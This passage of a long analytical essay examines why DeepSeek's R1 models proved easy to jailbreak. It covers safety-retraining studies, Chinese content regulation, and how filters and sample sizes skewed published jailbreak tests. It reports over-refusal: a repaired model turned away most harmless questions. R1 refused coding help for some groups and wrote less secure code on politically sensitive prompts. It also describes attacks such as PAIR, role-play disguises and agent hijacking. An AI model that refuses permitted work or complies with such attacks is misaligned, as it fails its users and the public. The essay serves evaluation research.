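| 14B | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 68.0 → 69.1 | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| 32B | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 71.0 → 69.9 | 94.0% → 79.2% |

The safety gains are large, and the reasoning losses are small. The paper reports that average ability rose slightly in four of the five models, but its average includes a test of truthfulness, on which every model improved. Without that test, the average fell by about 0.8 to 2 points in four of the five models.

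The main drawback of the repair was that it made the model less useful. The repaired 7-billion-parameter model fully answered fewer than one in ten of the harmless questions, although the paper describes the rise in refusals of harmless questions as slight. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest this happened because their training data lacked harmless prompts. A company with a popular chatbot couldn't have released a model like that, so a usable repair would have taken more work than training on 15,000 refusals.

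The repair also tended to be weaker in the larger models. After it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still complied fully with 6.6% of a set of harmful prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and the 32-billion-parameter model with 31.8%. R1 is about 20 times larger than the 32-billion-parameter model, so these results are weak evidence of how the same data would affect it.

Before the repair, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.25 on plain requests. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model of the same size, was much better at refusing them and scored 0.04. Under the PAIR jailbreak, however, QwQ-32B did no better than DeepSeek's model, scoring 0.75 to its 0.73. More safety training of the usual kind might therefore have done little to improve the jailbreak results that made R1 notorious.

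### Whether the repairs held under other attacks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues included jailbreaks in their training data but don't say how closely these resembled the ones in their tests. Two other groups have since attacked their models. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on a rival method, reports that their 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 blocked 94% of attacks with PAIR, 89% with a second method and 98% with a third.

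Those excellent rates may come partly from the model refusing almost anything that sounds risky, since it also turned away most of the harmless questions. *STAR-S* (2026), another paper promoting its own method, found that RealSafe-R1 did well against most jailbreaks but struggled with one called CodeChameleon. It found only moderate gains from SafeChain and STAR-1, the two sets of safety examples discussed earlier. The repairs therefore worked against some unfamiliar attacks but left gaps that a persistent attacker could find.

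Good results also depend on choosing the right examples. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* reports that training on safe responses taken directly from R1 did not make models significantly safer. The researchers traced this to five risky patterns in the responses, and addressing those patterns improved safety substantially. They also found that short or template-based reasoning worked about as well as long reasoning. A developer could therefore put a fair amount of effort into safety training and see little improvement.

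### Repairing the full R1

Huawei and Zhejiang University worked on R1 itself, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. They called their model DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a name that Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom also gave to a separate repaired version of R1. According to the Huawei and Zhejiang project's documentation, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, the developers wrote safety examples in Chinese and English, based on laws and "core values", each with a chain of thought and a safe reply. They fine-tuned R1 on these and then used reinforcement learning to improve its behaviour further.

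The results come from Huawei and appear in a Reuters report published by The Standard, *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*. The model's defenses worked almost 100% of the time against common harmful requests, including those involving politically sensitive topics and illegal activities. When testers disguised the requests, for example through role-play, the rate fell to 40%. Huawei put the overall rate at 83%, which it said was 8% to 15% better than several other models, including the original R1.

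The loss of ability was less than 1%. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*, adds that the ability tests covered knowledge, mathematical reasoning and a kind of text generation, and that the harmful requests fell into 14 types.

If the 8% to 15% gain is in percentage points, the original R1 scored at least 68% on the same tests and the repair added no more than 15 points. Some of that gain may have come from political topics, which US jailbreak testers don't count as harms. Neither The Standard nor Jackson gives the original R1's score on disguised requests, so the improvement on those is unknown, but a model that complies with 60% of them is still easy to jailbreak.

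Huawei's repair is also hard to call modest. It used 1,000 of the company's Ascend chips, while DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, and Huawei didn't say how long it used them. For plain requests, the two repair projects support the view that DeepSeek put in little effort, because extra training worked well with little loss of reasoning ability. For jailbreaks, the results from the full model are much less encouraging.

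### Low scores as evidence of low spending

Hartford gives no figures for what DeepSeek or any US company spent on safety training. His argument is partly circular because he infers that DeepSeek spent little from how easy R1 is to jailbreak, then uses the low spending to explain why it is easy to jailbreak.

The training record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on test scores, and it shows real but limited effort. DeepSeek labelled about seven times as many responses as RealSafe-R1 had training examples, but used them to train a grader that scored R1's responses only briefly. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained the RealSafe-R1 models directly on refusals. The record doesn't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic did at the same stage, so it can't establish that DeepSeek did less.

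### Leaving the filters to others

DeepSeek could also answer that it never meant the weights to be used without other safeguards. Its own service compares each user message with a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to V3, which checks them against 11 written safety standards. The service can then withdraw the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* reproduces the full instructions for this check and advises anyone who offers R1 as a service to build something similar. Hartford similarly recommends a separate guard model to screen both prompts and responses.

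This division of labour is reasonable for a bank or a school that runs a chatbot and wants to control what users can get from it. It doesn't stop someone who downloads R1 in order to misuse it. DeepSeek could reply that such a person can also fine-tune the refusals away, as FAR.AI did with both DeepSeek's and US models. That is a fair point about determined attackers, but it is a defence of doing little safety training and doesn't contradict the claim that DeepSeek chose to do little.

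Agent hijacking is harder for a content filter to catch, because the planted instruction may look harmless. None of DeepSeek's 11 standards deals with instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The paper also describes no training against hijacking, and it lists the inability to use tools such as search engines among R1's limitations. R1 may therefore be weak as an agent because DeepSeek hadn't yet designed it for that work, which is a different kind of neglect from putting little effort into refusals.

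## The view that Chinese regulation steered safety work towards political content

R1 and R1-0528 complied with almost all of the jailbroken requests in Cisco's and CAISI's tests, yet R1 reliably deflects questions about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. On this view, DeepSeek carefully aligned its models to Chinese rules, and US testers measured harms that are less important under those rules.

Many people in the US accept the political part of this argument. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, states that DeepSeek aligns its results with Communist Party propaganda "as required by Chinese law". The Washington Times (2025) reported that Promptfoo, an AI security firm, called DeepSeek "beholden to CCP policy" and found signs of this even in the open model. But the rules explain the jailbreak results only if they also drew effort away from preventing misuse, or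 gave DeepSeek no reason to make that effort, and there is much less evidence for either.

### What the rules require

The basic rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, and requires providers to prevent discrimination. Under Article 17, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Companies had filed 663 models by 1 December 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues,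 2026).

In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published technical requirements called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which name more than 30 risks. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes them as the criteria for the Article 17 assessment. According to the translators' introduction, some of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, are recognised internationally, while others are specific to China's censored internet.

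The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. Its list of drafting organisations includes DeepSeek, but the 2024 document's list does not. R1 came out before the national standard, and V3.2 and V4 after it.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

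| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | 50 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, violence and obscenity, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Other people's rights | 7 | 20 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy |
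| Needs of sensitive services | 2 | 20 | Inaccurate or unreliable answers in medicine or finance |

The provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The main pass marks are:

- At least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.
- The model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.
- It refuses no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

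The questions a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that declined to discuss Chinese politics would therefore fail, so a developer has to teach it acceptable answers.

It is unclear how strictly officials enforce these requirements. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that its tougher measures were enforceable, given fierce competition between Chinese AI companies.

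### Services and downloaded weights

These duties fall on companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. The central government's measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public there. Neither the measures nor the standard imposes a separate duty on those who publish model weights. Someone abroad who downloads R1 for private use has no obligations under either document. A company that offers the public in mainland China a chatbot built on R1 is a provider and has these duties itself.

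Two provisions nevertheless give developers a reason to train the limits into the model. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a filter can't help a provider reach it. The measures also require providers who find illegal content to correct the problem with further training. DeepSeek publishes the models it serves, so any limits it trains into them for its Chinese users also affect everyone who downloads the weights.

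### Political limits in R1

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied these limits in *R1dacted*. They gathered questions on topics that Chinese censors suppress, mostly from Reddit and Twitter posts. They discarded any that one of three US models flagged as harmful, then kept the roughly 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 answered 97.3% of these with a stock response favourable to China and refused the other 2.7% outright. This is what one would expect from rules that penalise both refusals to discuss China and unacceptable answers.

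Promptfoo reported that DeepSeek rejected 85% of 1,156 politically sensitive questions. Naseh and colleagues examined a public set of the same size, apparently the same one, and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of those questions. Many of them asked for help with something harmful, so Promptfoo's 85% is weak evidence of specifically Chinese restrictions.

V3 censored only about 13% of the 10,030 questions, and each of the distilled R1 models censored 0.3% or less. The comparison overstates how much more R1 censored, because the researchers had selected questions that R1 censored. They also ran V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which may have affected its answers. Still, the distilled models were trained on the same collection of samples as R1, so those samples probably contained little political training. R1 may have learned to censor in the final round of reinforcement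 learning, when DeepSeek used its safety grader. If so, some of R1's brief safety training dealt with political content, as this view predicts.

But that training needn't have taken much effort. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science barely changed. If political limits take so little training, they are unlikely to have used up the resources DeepSeek had for other safeguards.

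R1's answers on political topics can also depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on China-sensitive topics to several models. R1's answers diverged from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but the answers of a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on US political topics. So some users of R1 won't encounter political limits, though the weights may still contain them, because a host can change a model's behaviour with its own settings or instructions.

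### The same request in Beijing and Atlanta

A model could refuse political questions because it is cautious about everything. To rule this out, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models to help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The three versions were set in Chinese, American and invented cities.

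The four main Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government. General caution wouldn't produce either pattern. Research on Chinese internet censorship has similarly found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action.

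Liu and colleagues also compared 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political ones of similar severity. This tests the regulatory explanation more directly, by checking whether Chinese models concentrate their refusals on politics. The difference between Chinese and US refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But this could easily be chance, because the study had only four models from each country, and about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large. Liu and colleagues add that their design can't show whether regulation caused any of these patterns, since the models also differ in training data and in their developers' other choices.

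### CAISI's scores for political narratives

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation included 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. CAISI counted how often each model repeated Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. Ticong reported that V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models.

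CAISI (2025) later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and narratives. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Scores from the two sets of questions aren't comparable, so Kimi's 26% doesn't show that it is more partisan than V3.1.

Both models repeated more of these narratives in Chinese, as would be expected if they were trained to follow rules written for the public in mainland China. The difference could also have a simpler cause, since models learn Chinese from text that censors and state media have already shaped.

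R1-0528 scored about as high as Kimi in Chinese, and CAISI called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested. But NIST had described R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the earlier evaluation. If political training had displaced work on other safeguards, the most censored model should have been among the least secure. This result counts against the regulatory explanation, although three models are too few to settle the matter.

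### Political words and insecure code

Political training might also have side effects on unrelated tasks. The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for them in code that R1 wrote. It used the full model, without the filters of DeepSeek's own service, and set it 50 coding tasks. It described the customer for each task in 121 ways, for example by mentioning Tibet or a US retailer. R1 attempted each version five times, giving 30,250 responses, and another model graded the security of the code.

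CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of R1's code was vulnerable when the prompt mentioned nothing politically sensitive, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its chain of thought and then refused in its final answer.

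CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 to follow Chinese rules, and that R1 had learned negative associations with certain groups. It compared the result to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. The company said it lacked the information to establish the cause.

The refusals are good evidence of political limits in the weights, but the insecure code is harder to interpret. The Tibet figure comes from 250 responses to one of 121 descriptions, so the pattern across several politically sensitive groups matters more than that number. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often in a more extreme form, in the 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. That model censored only 0.15% of the questions in *R1dacted*, so if political training caused the insecure code, the effect should be weaker there. The study also measured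 mistakes in ordinary coding work, not compliance with malicious requests.

### Safety tests in Chinese and English

If DeepSeek built its safeguards mainly to satisfy Chinese regulators, its models should do well on the regulators' own list of harms, especially in Chinese. Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, came close to testing this. They wrote 3,100 test cases covering the 31 risks in TC260's 2024 document and put them to V3 and R1 in both languages. They left the results for sensitive services out because grading them would have required experts. The table shows the percentage of responses that were unsafe:

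| Kind of harm | V3, Chinese | V3, English | R1, Chinese | R1, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 4.5% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59.5% |
| Discrimination | 14.1% | 21.1% | 27.3% | 54.3% |
| Commercial misconduct | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| Other people's rights | 6.1% | 9.4% | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| Average | 9.3% | 12.9% | 22.5% | 62.2% |

Ying and colleagues report that unsafe responses were on average 21.7 percentage points more common in English than in Chinese. Almost all of that difference comes from R1, whose rate was about 40 points higher in English. V3's rate was less than 4 points higher. For commercial misconduct, V3 did slightly better in English.

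Some of this evidence supports a regulatory cause. Both models were safer in Chinese overall, and in Chinese both did best on core socialist values, the group that includes the political risks. But V3 and R1 came from the same company under the same rules, less than a month apart, so regulation can't explain why R1 was so much weaker in English when V3 was not.

R1 also did poorly by the regulators' own measure. In Chinese, 22.5% of its responses were unsafe, more than twice the 10% that the national standard now allows, while V3's 9.3% was just within the limit. The comparison is rough because the standard came later and Ying and colleagues may have asked harder questions than a company would use to test its own model. Huawei and Zhejiang University later retrained R1, which also suggests that the original didn't meet the needs of Chinese services.

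### Violence, discrimination and missing harms

The rules are less political than this view implies. Of the 31 risks in the national standard, only three are mainly about protecting the state: subversion, harm to national security or image, and separatism. The quotas for individual risks total 1,130 questions, including 150 for those three and 450 for discrimination. A company that followed the list closely would have spent more time on discrimination than on politics, and some on terrorism and violence.

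The list does not name chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking, the dangers US testers examine most closely. A provider would have to fit them under terrorism, violence or the general ban on illegal content. DeepSeek's public account of what it screens out of its training data does not name them either. The regulatory explanation is therefore more plausible as a claim that the rules gave these dangers little attention, regardless of how they treated politics. This version fits R1's poor results on chemical, biological and cyber requests, but not its high rates of unsafe English responses on discrimination and other people's rights, which the rules cover explicitly.

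Chinese rules and US-style safeguards also do not conflict strongly. Cui and colleagues tested 20 models in Chinese on 2,303 questions based on China's content requirements. Chinese models led by the most on constitutional questions and core socialist values, and by less on commercial topics. But 5 of the 11 non-Chinese models also met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 complied 98.3% of the time and GPT-5.1 95.7%, compared with 86.4% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Refusals probably helped some models, since declining a sensitive question often counts as compliance. Even so, a model can satisfy most of China's content rules and have strong general safeguards.

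No US federal law required OpenAI or Anthropic to build the stronger safeguards that testers found in their models. They built them for reasons such as company policy and commercial reputation, and nothing in the Chinese rules stopped DeepSeek from doing the same. Regulation might explain why DeepSeek was under no legal pressure to do more, but its choice not to do more still reflected the company's priorities.

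### Blocking a topic and resisting an attack

A rule about what a model must refuse doesn't determine how well its refusals withstand an attack. The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard calls for providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but assessors check this by reading documents and logs, and none of the pass marks depends on resisting a jailbreak. A model whose refusals fail under attack could therefore pass if it handled plain questions well.

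Chinese models may still resist attacks better on political subjects, where their developers have the most to lose. Cui and colleagues found some evidence of this when they added simple jailbreak instructions to their constitutional questions. The Chinese models' average compliance with the rules fell from 97.0% to 90.6%, while the other models' fell from 88.6% to 61.4%. But Liu and colleagues used a stronger automated attack on political requests and found that the strictest models were not the hardest to jailbreak.

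Ying and colleagues provide more direct evidence on DeepSeek's own models. When they added typical jailbreaks to their Chinese test cases, attacks on V3 succeeded at least 97% of the time in all ten categories they reported, including subversion and separatism. Attacks succeeded far less often against some other Chinese developers' models. For R1, the success rate was 91% for subversion, compared with 82% for terrorism and 88% for violence, so jailbreaks worked at least as well on the content that the Chinese state most wants to suppress.

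## The view that the tests exaggerated the gaps

According to this view, the tests themselves produced at least part of the measured gaps. In the other four explanations, the measurements are accurate and the gaps come from how, why or where DeepSeek built its models. Testers often ran DeepSeek's weights without filters and compared them with US models that had filters. Some used only a few dozen requests, and several had a commercial or political interest in the result.

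DeepSeek's own figures are the best support for the complaint about filters, but they also show that R1 without a filter was much easier to jailbreak than its rivals.

### DeepSeek's safety report

For the safety report in the appendix of its R1 paper, DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 both alone and with its risk control system, in which V3 reviews conversations that contain certain keywords. It gave each rival model only one score, and acknowledged that this score reflects both the model's trained refusals and any filters around it. The fair comparison with a hosted US model is therefore R1 with its risk control system.

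The report starts with six public benchmarks. DeepSeek ran two of them, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, and took the scores for the other four from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford. Higher scores are safer:

| Model | HarmBench | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with filter | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| R1 alone | 35.0% | 85.9% |
| R1 alone, chain of thought hidden | 58.0% | 89.7% |
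| V3 with filter | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| V3 alone | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7% | 92.2% |

The filter raised R1's average by 9 points. The whole increase comes from HarmBench, because DeepSeek reported only one score for R1 on each of the other five benchmarks. DeepSeek attributed R1's low HarmBench score to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which few people have in mind when they call a model dangerous.

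R1 also lost 23 points on HarmBench for what it wrote in its chain of thought. OpenAI keeps o1's chain of thought private, so a tester who grades everything the models display grades much more of R1's text than of o1's. Grading R1's chain of thought is fair because users can read it, but it makes R1's refusals look weaker than they are.

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions on each of 28 kinds of harm, in Chinese and English. GPT-4o graded the 1,120 answers as safe, unsafe or refused, and agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o and 9.0% for o1. The filter cut R1's rate to 8.5% but raised its refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%.

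On questions about illegal behaviour, R1's unsafe rate was 28.9% without the filter, the highest of any model in the comparison, and 6.6% with it. DeepSeek wrote that R1 handled these questions exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter.

In a third test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages. A safe answer earned 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer none. R1 got 74.2% of the possible points on its own and 85.9% with the filter, compared with 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These results fit DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 alone is moderately safe and comparable to GPT-4o fairly well. But the version of GPT-4o it chose was eight months older than R1 and scored lowest among the rival models on both HarmBench and the six-benchmark average.

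### R1 under jailbreaks

DeepSeek then combined its in-house questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates:

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
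| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

Adding the filter to R1's weights cut its unsafe rate under jailbreaks by more than 80 percentage points, enough to move it from last in the table to first. This is the best evidence that a tester's choice of configuration can change the outcome of a safety test.

The filter even did better on jailbreaks than on plain questions, perhaps because jailbreaks often contain words on its keyword list. DeepSeek had also instructed V3 to check for attempts to manipulate the model. But the company tested its own filter against attacks it had chosen. The review also happens after each round of conversation, so a user may have read part of an answer before the service withdraws it. Not every route to DeepSeek's hosted models was this well protected, either. When Struppek and colleagues attacked V4-Pro through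 the official API in May 2026, they succeeded almost every time.

Without the filter, the claim that R1 is comparable to GPT-4o doesn't hold. Jailbreaks raised GPT-4o's unsafe rate by about 8 points and R1's by about 61. DeepSeek said that open models face worse jailbreak problems because people who run them locally have no risk control system. That explanation doesn't fit its own table well, because R1 was the outlier. Qwen2.5, also an open-weight model, did about as well as GPT-4o, and V3 without a filter was only 6 points worse than GPT-4o.

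V3 and R1 came from the same developer and were tested with the same questions, jailbreak templates and grader. Neither had a filter in the bare tests, so unequal filters can't explain the 50-point difference between them. The difference was much smaller in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, and Zhou and colleagues found R1 slightly harder to jailbreak than V3, so the size of the difference depends on the attacks.

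### Filters in CAISI's evaluations

Hosted models usually have some protection beyond their training. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests closed US models through their developers' APIs, notes that providers can add further defences and usually do.

CAISI described its test settings when it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. It reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services and, for the security and safeguard tests, left on their system-level safeguards, including any subject-specific classifiers. It ran the Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4, from downloaded weights on its own servers without adding filters. CAISI chose these settings to match what the public gets from the US companies and what someone gets by hosting the Chinese models. It warned that testing through the Chinese developers' APIs might give different results, especially for security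 and safeguards.

CAISI could have made a more equal comparison. For its capability tests, it had versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards switched off but trained refusals still in place. Jailbreak tests on those versions would have shown how much of the US lead came from training, but the assessment reports safeguard results only for versions with filters.

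The configuration in the better-known September 2025 evaluation is less clear. NIST didn't mention filters in its announcement, but CAISI probably reached the closed US models through a hosted service, with whatever filters the service had. If so, the gap between R1-0528's 94% and the US models' 8% reflects differences in both training and filters, and the announcement doesn't show how much each contributed.

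A model can still do well on these tests without filters. GLM-5.2 also ran without them in CAISI's tests. It refused most of the malicious cyber requests even under a jailbreak, and none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.

### Which comparison answers which question

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be validly compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each test measures its own quantity accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, a flaw that enrolling more patients wouldn't fix.

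The quantity a jailbreak test measures depends on the attacker's goal, what counts as success and the conditions of the attack, including the model's settings. So no one can judge whether a configuration is unfair without knowing what the tester was trying to measure.

A test of whether DeepSeek's training produced weak refusals should run both companies' models with the same filters, or ideally with none. Otherwise the tester credits OpenAI's training with every request that OpenAI's filter blocked. The test should also use the same attacks and number of attempts for each model, and treat visible reasoning the same way.

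If the question is how much risk a model creates for its users or for the public, the tester should use the configuration that people will actually encounter. That varies from person to person:

- Someone choosing between DeepSeek's app and ChatGPT needs results for both services with their filters on.
- A company that plans to run R1 behind its own guard model needs a test of the two together. R1's score alone would exaggerate the company's risk.
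- Someone who wants help with a crime can download the weights and avoid DeepSeek's filter, but can't remove OpenAI's. For this person, bare DeepSeek weights against a filtered US service is the realistic comparison.

CAISI's setup suits the last case and may even understate the danger. CAISI points out that people who host an open-weight model can also remove its refusals, so a test that uses only prompts measures only the minimum risk of misuse.

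The same setup gives poor evidence about the effects of training. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods had compromised R1's safety, but it credited o1's better result to "model guardrails" without saying whether those were trained refusals or separate filters.

A model's reasoning setting matters as well as its filters. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested models at high reasoning levels on the grounds that these are close to their most robust settings. Testers who score V3.1 or a later DeepSeek model should report whether they used its thinking mode.

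### What fifty requests can show

Cisco drew its 50 requests at random. A different 50 would have given somewhat different rates, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the rate on all 400 in HarmBench. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on the role of chance in jailbreak tests, uses the Wilson interval, which still works when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The more common approximation would give R1's 100% a margin of error of zero. For a rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the ends of the Wilson interval are:

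(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*), where *z* = 1.96

For R1, *p* is 1, and the lower end simplifies to *n* ÷ (*n* + *z*²), or 50 ÷ 53.84, which is about 93%. These are the intervals for all six models:

| Model | Requests jailbroken, out of 50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 50 | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 87% to 99% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 74% to 93% |
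| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 50% to 76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 24% to 50% |
| o1-preview | 13 | 16% to 40% |

R1's interval overlaps heavily with Llama's. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally easy to jailbreak. Llama resisted only two requests, and R1 resisted none. Chance alone would put both resisted requests among Llama's 50 results with a probability of 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%, and both among R1's 50 equally often. The *p*-value is therefore about 0.5, so the test provides no real evidence that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama 3.1.

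The difference from GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance, with a *p*-value of about 0.01. For o1-preview, the *p*-value is less than one in a billion. Fisher's test treats the two sets of requests as independent, although Cisco probably gave every model the same 50. A test for paired results gives nearly the same *p*-values, 0.5 for Llama and 0.016 for GPT-4o.

Fifty requests are therefore enough to distinguish R1 from the strongest US model, but not from the weakest. On Anthropic's 24 questions about biological weapons, Fisher's test gives *p*-values of roughly 0.015 and 0.03 for the differences between R1-0528 and the two Claude models. Chance is an unlikely explanation there too, though less unlikely than for the gap between R1 and the strongest US model.

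A larger test would mainly help distinguish models with similar scores. *GuidedBench* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, used repeated resampling to measure how precision changes with the number of requests. With 200 requests, the average uncertainty interval was about 6 points wide, and most of the improvement in precision had come by the first 100.

These calculations account only for random variation in which requests a tester draws. They leave out errors from the choice of attack, the number of attempts or the grading. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such errors the bigger problem in comparisons of attack success rates.

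### The same benchmark with and without an attack

R1 has at least three very different scores on HarmBench. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, 30% of its responses to plain requests were harmful. DeepSeek's own score for R1 without a filter implies a rate of 65%. R1 failed on every request in Cisco's test, which used attacks. DeepSeek's rate is higher than *Thoughtology*'s at least partly because it includes copyright requests, which *Thoughtology* leaves out. The two also used different graders.

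DeepSeek's results for plain requests can be set beside Cisco's results under attack:

| Model | Unsafe, plain requests (DeepSeek) | Jailbroken (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 65.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 86% |
| o1 (o1-preview in Cisco's test) | 16.0% | 26% |

The attack narrowed the gap between R1 and GPT-4o from 38 points to 14, because GPT-4o also failed more often and R1's failure rate couldn't exceed 100%. The gap between R1 and OpenAI's reasoning model grew from 49 points to 74. If only R1's final answers count, its failure rate without the attack drops to 42%. The attack then hardly changes the gap with GPT-4o and widens the gap with OpenAI's reasoning model much more.

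So an attack can hide the difference between two models or magnify it, depending on how well the other model resists. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek and Cisco used different samples and graders and may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Still, it shows that a headline about "R1 against US models" leaves out the most important detail, which is the US model tested.

The choice of attack matters just as much, because strong attacks can exaggerate a gap between models and weak ones can make a model look safer than it is. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad set of safety tests, found that V3.2 complied with 0.33% of harmful requests without an attack and 9.60% with jailbreaks. Those low rates may understate V3.2's weakness, because the public jailbreak that beat V4-Pro every time had first circulated for use against V3.2.

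V3.2-Speciale, the variant for hard reasoning problems, did far worse on the same benchmark, at 11.67% without an attack and 45.33% with jailbreaks. A tester who chose it to represent DeepSeek would have reported almost five times V3.2's rate under jailbreaks.

Testers even disagree about how DeepSeek's models rank against each other. NIST called R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in its 2025 evaluation, but Promptfoo, the AI security vendor, gave it a lower pass rate than the original R1. At least one of those rankings probably reflects the choice of test more than a general difference between the models.

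In another test, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored slightly better than GPT-4o. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how often malicious instructions led an agent that acts in a physical environment to cause the intended harm. Without added guardrails, the rate across five jailbreaks averaged 41.91% with V3.2 and 47.74% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was an older model by then, so the result doesn't show that V3.2 matches current US models.

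### Attempts and graders

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tester's choices can change a result. The study tried eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of grading the responses. The simplest grader counted an attack as successful if the response contained no listed refusal phrase. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that judged whether the response was specific and convincing.

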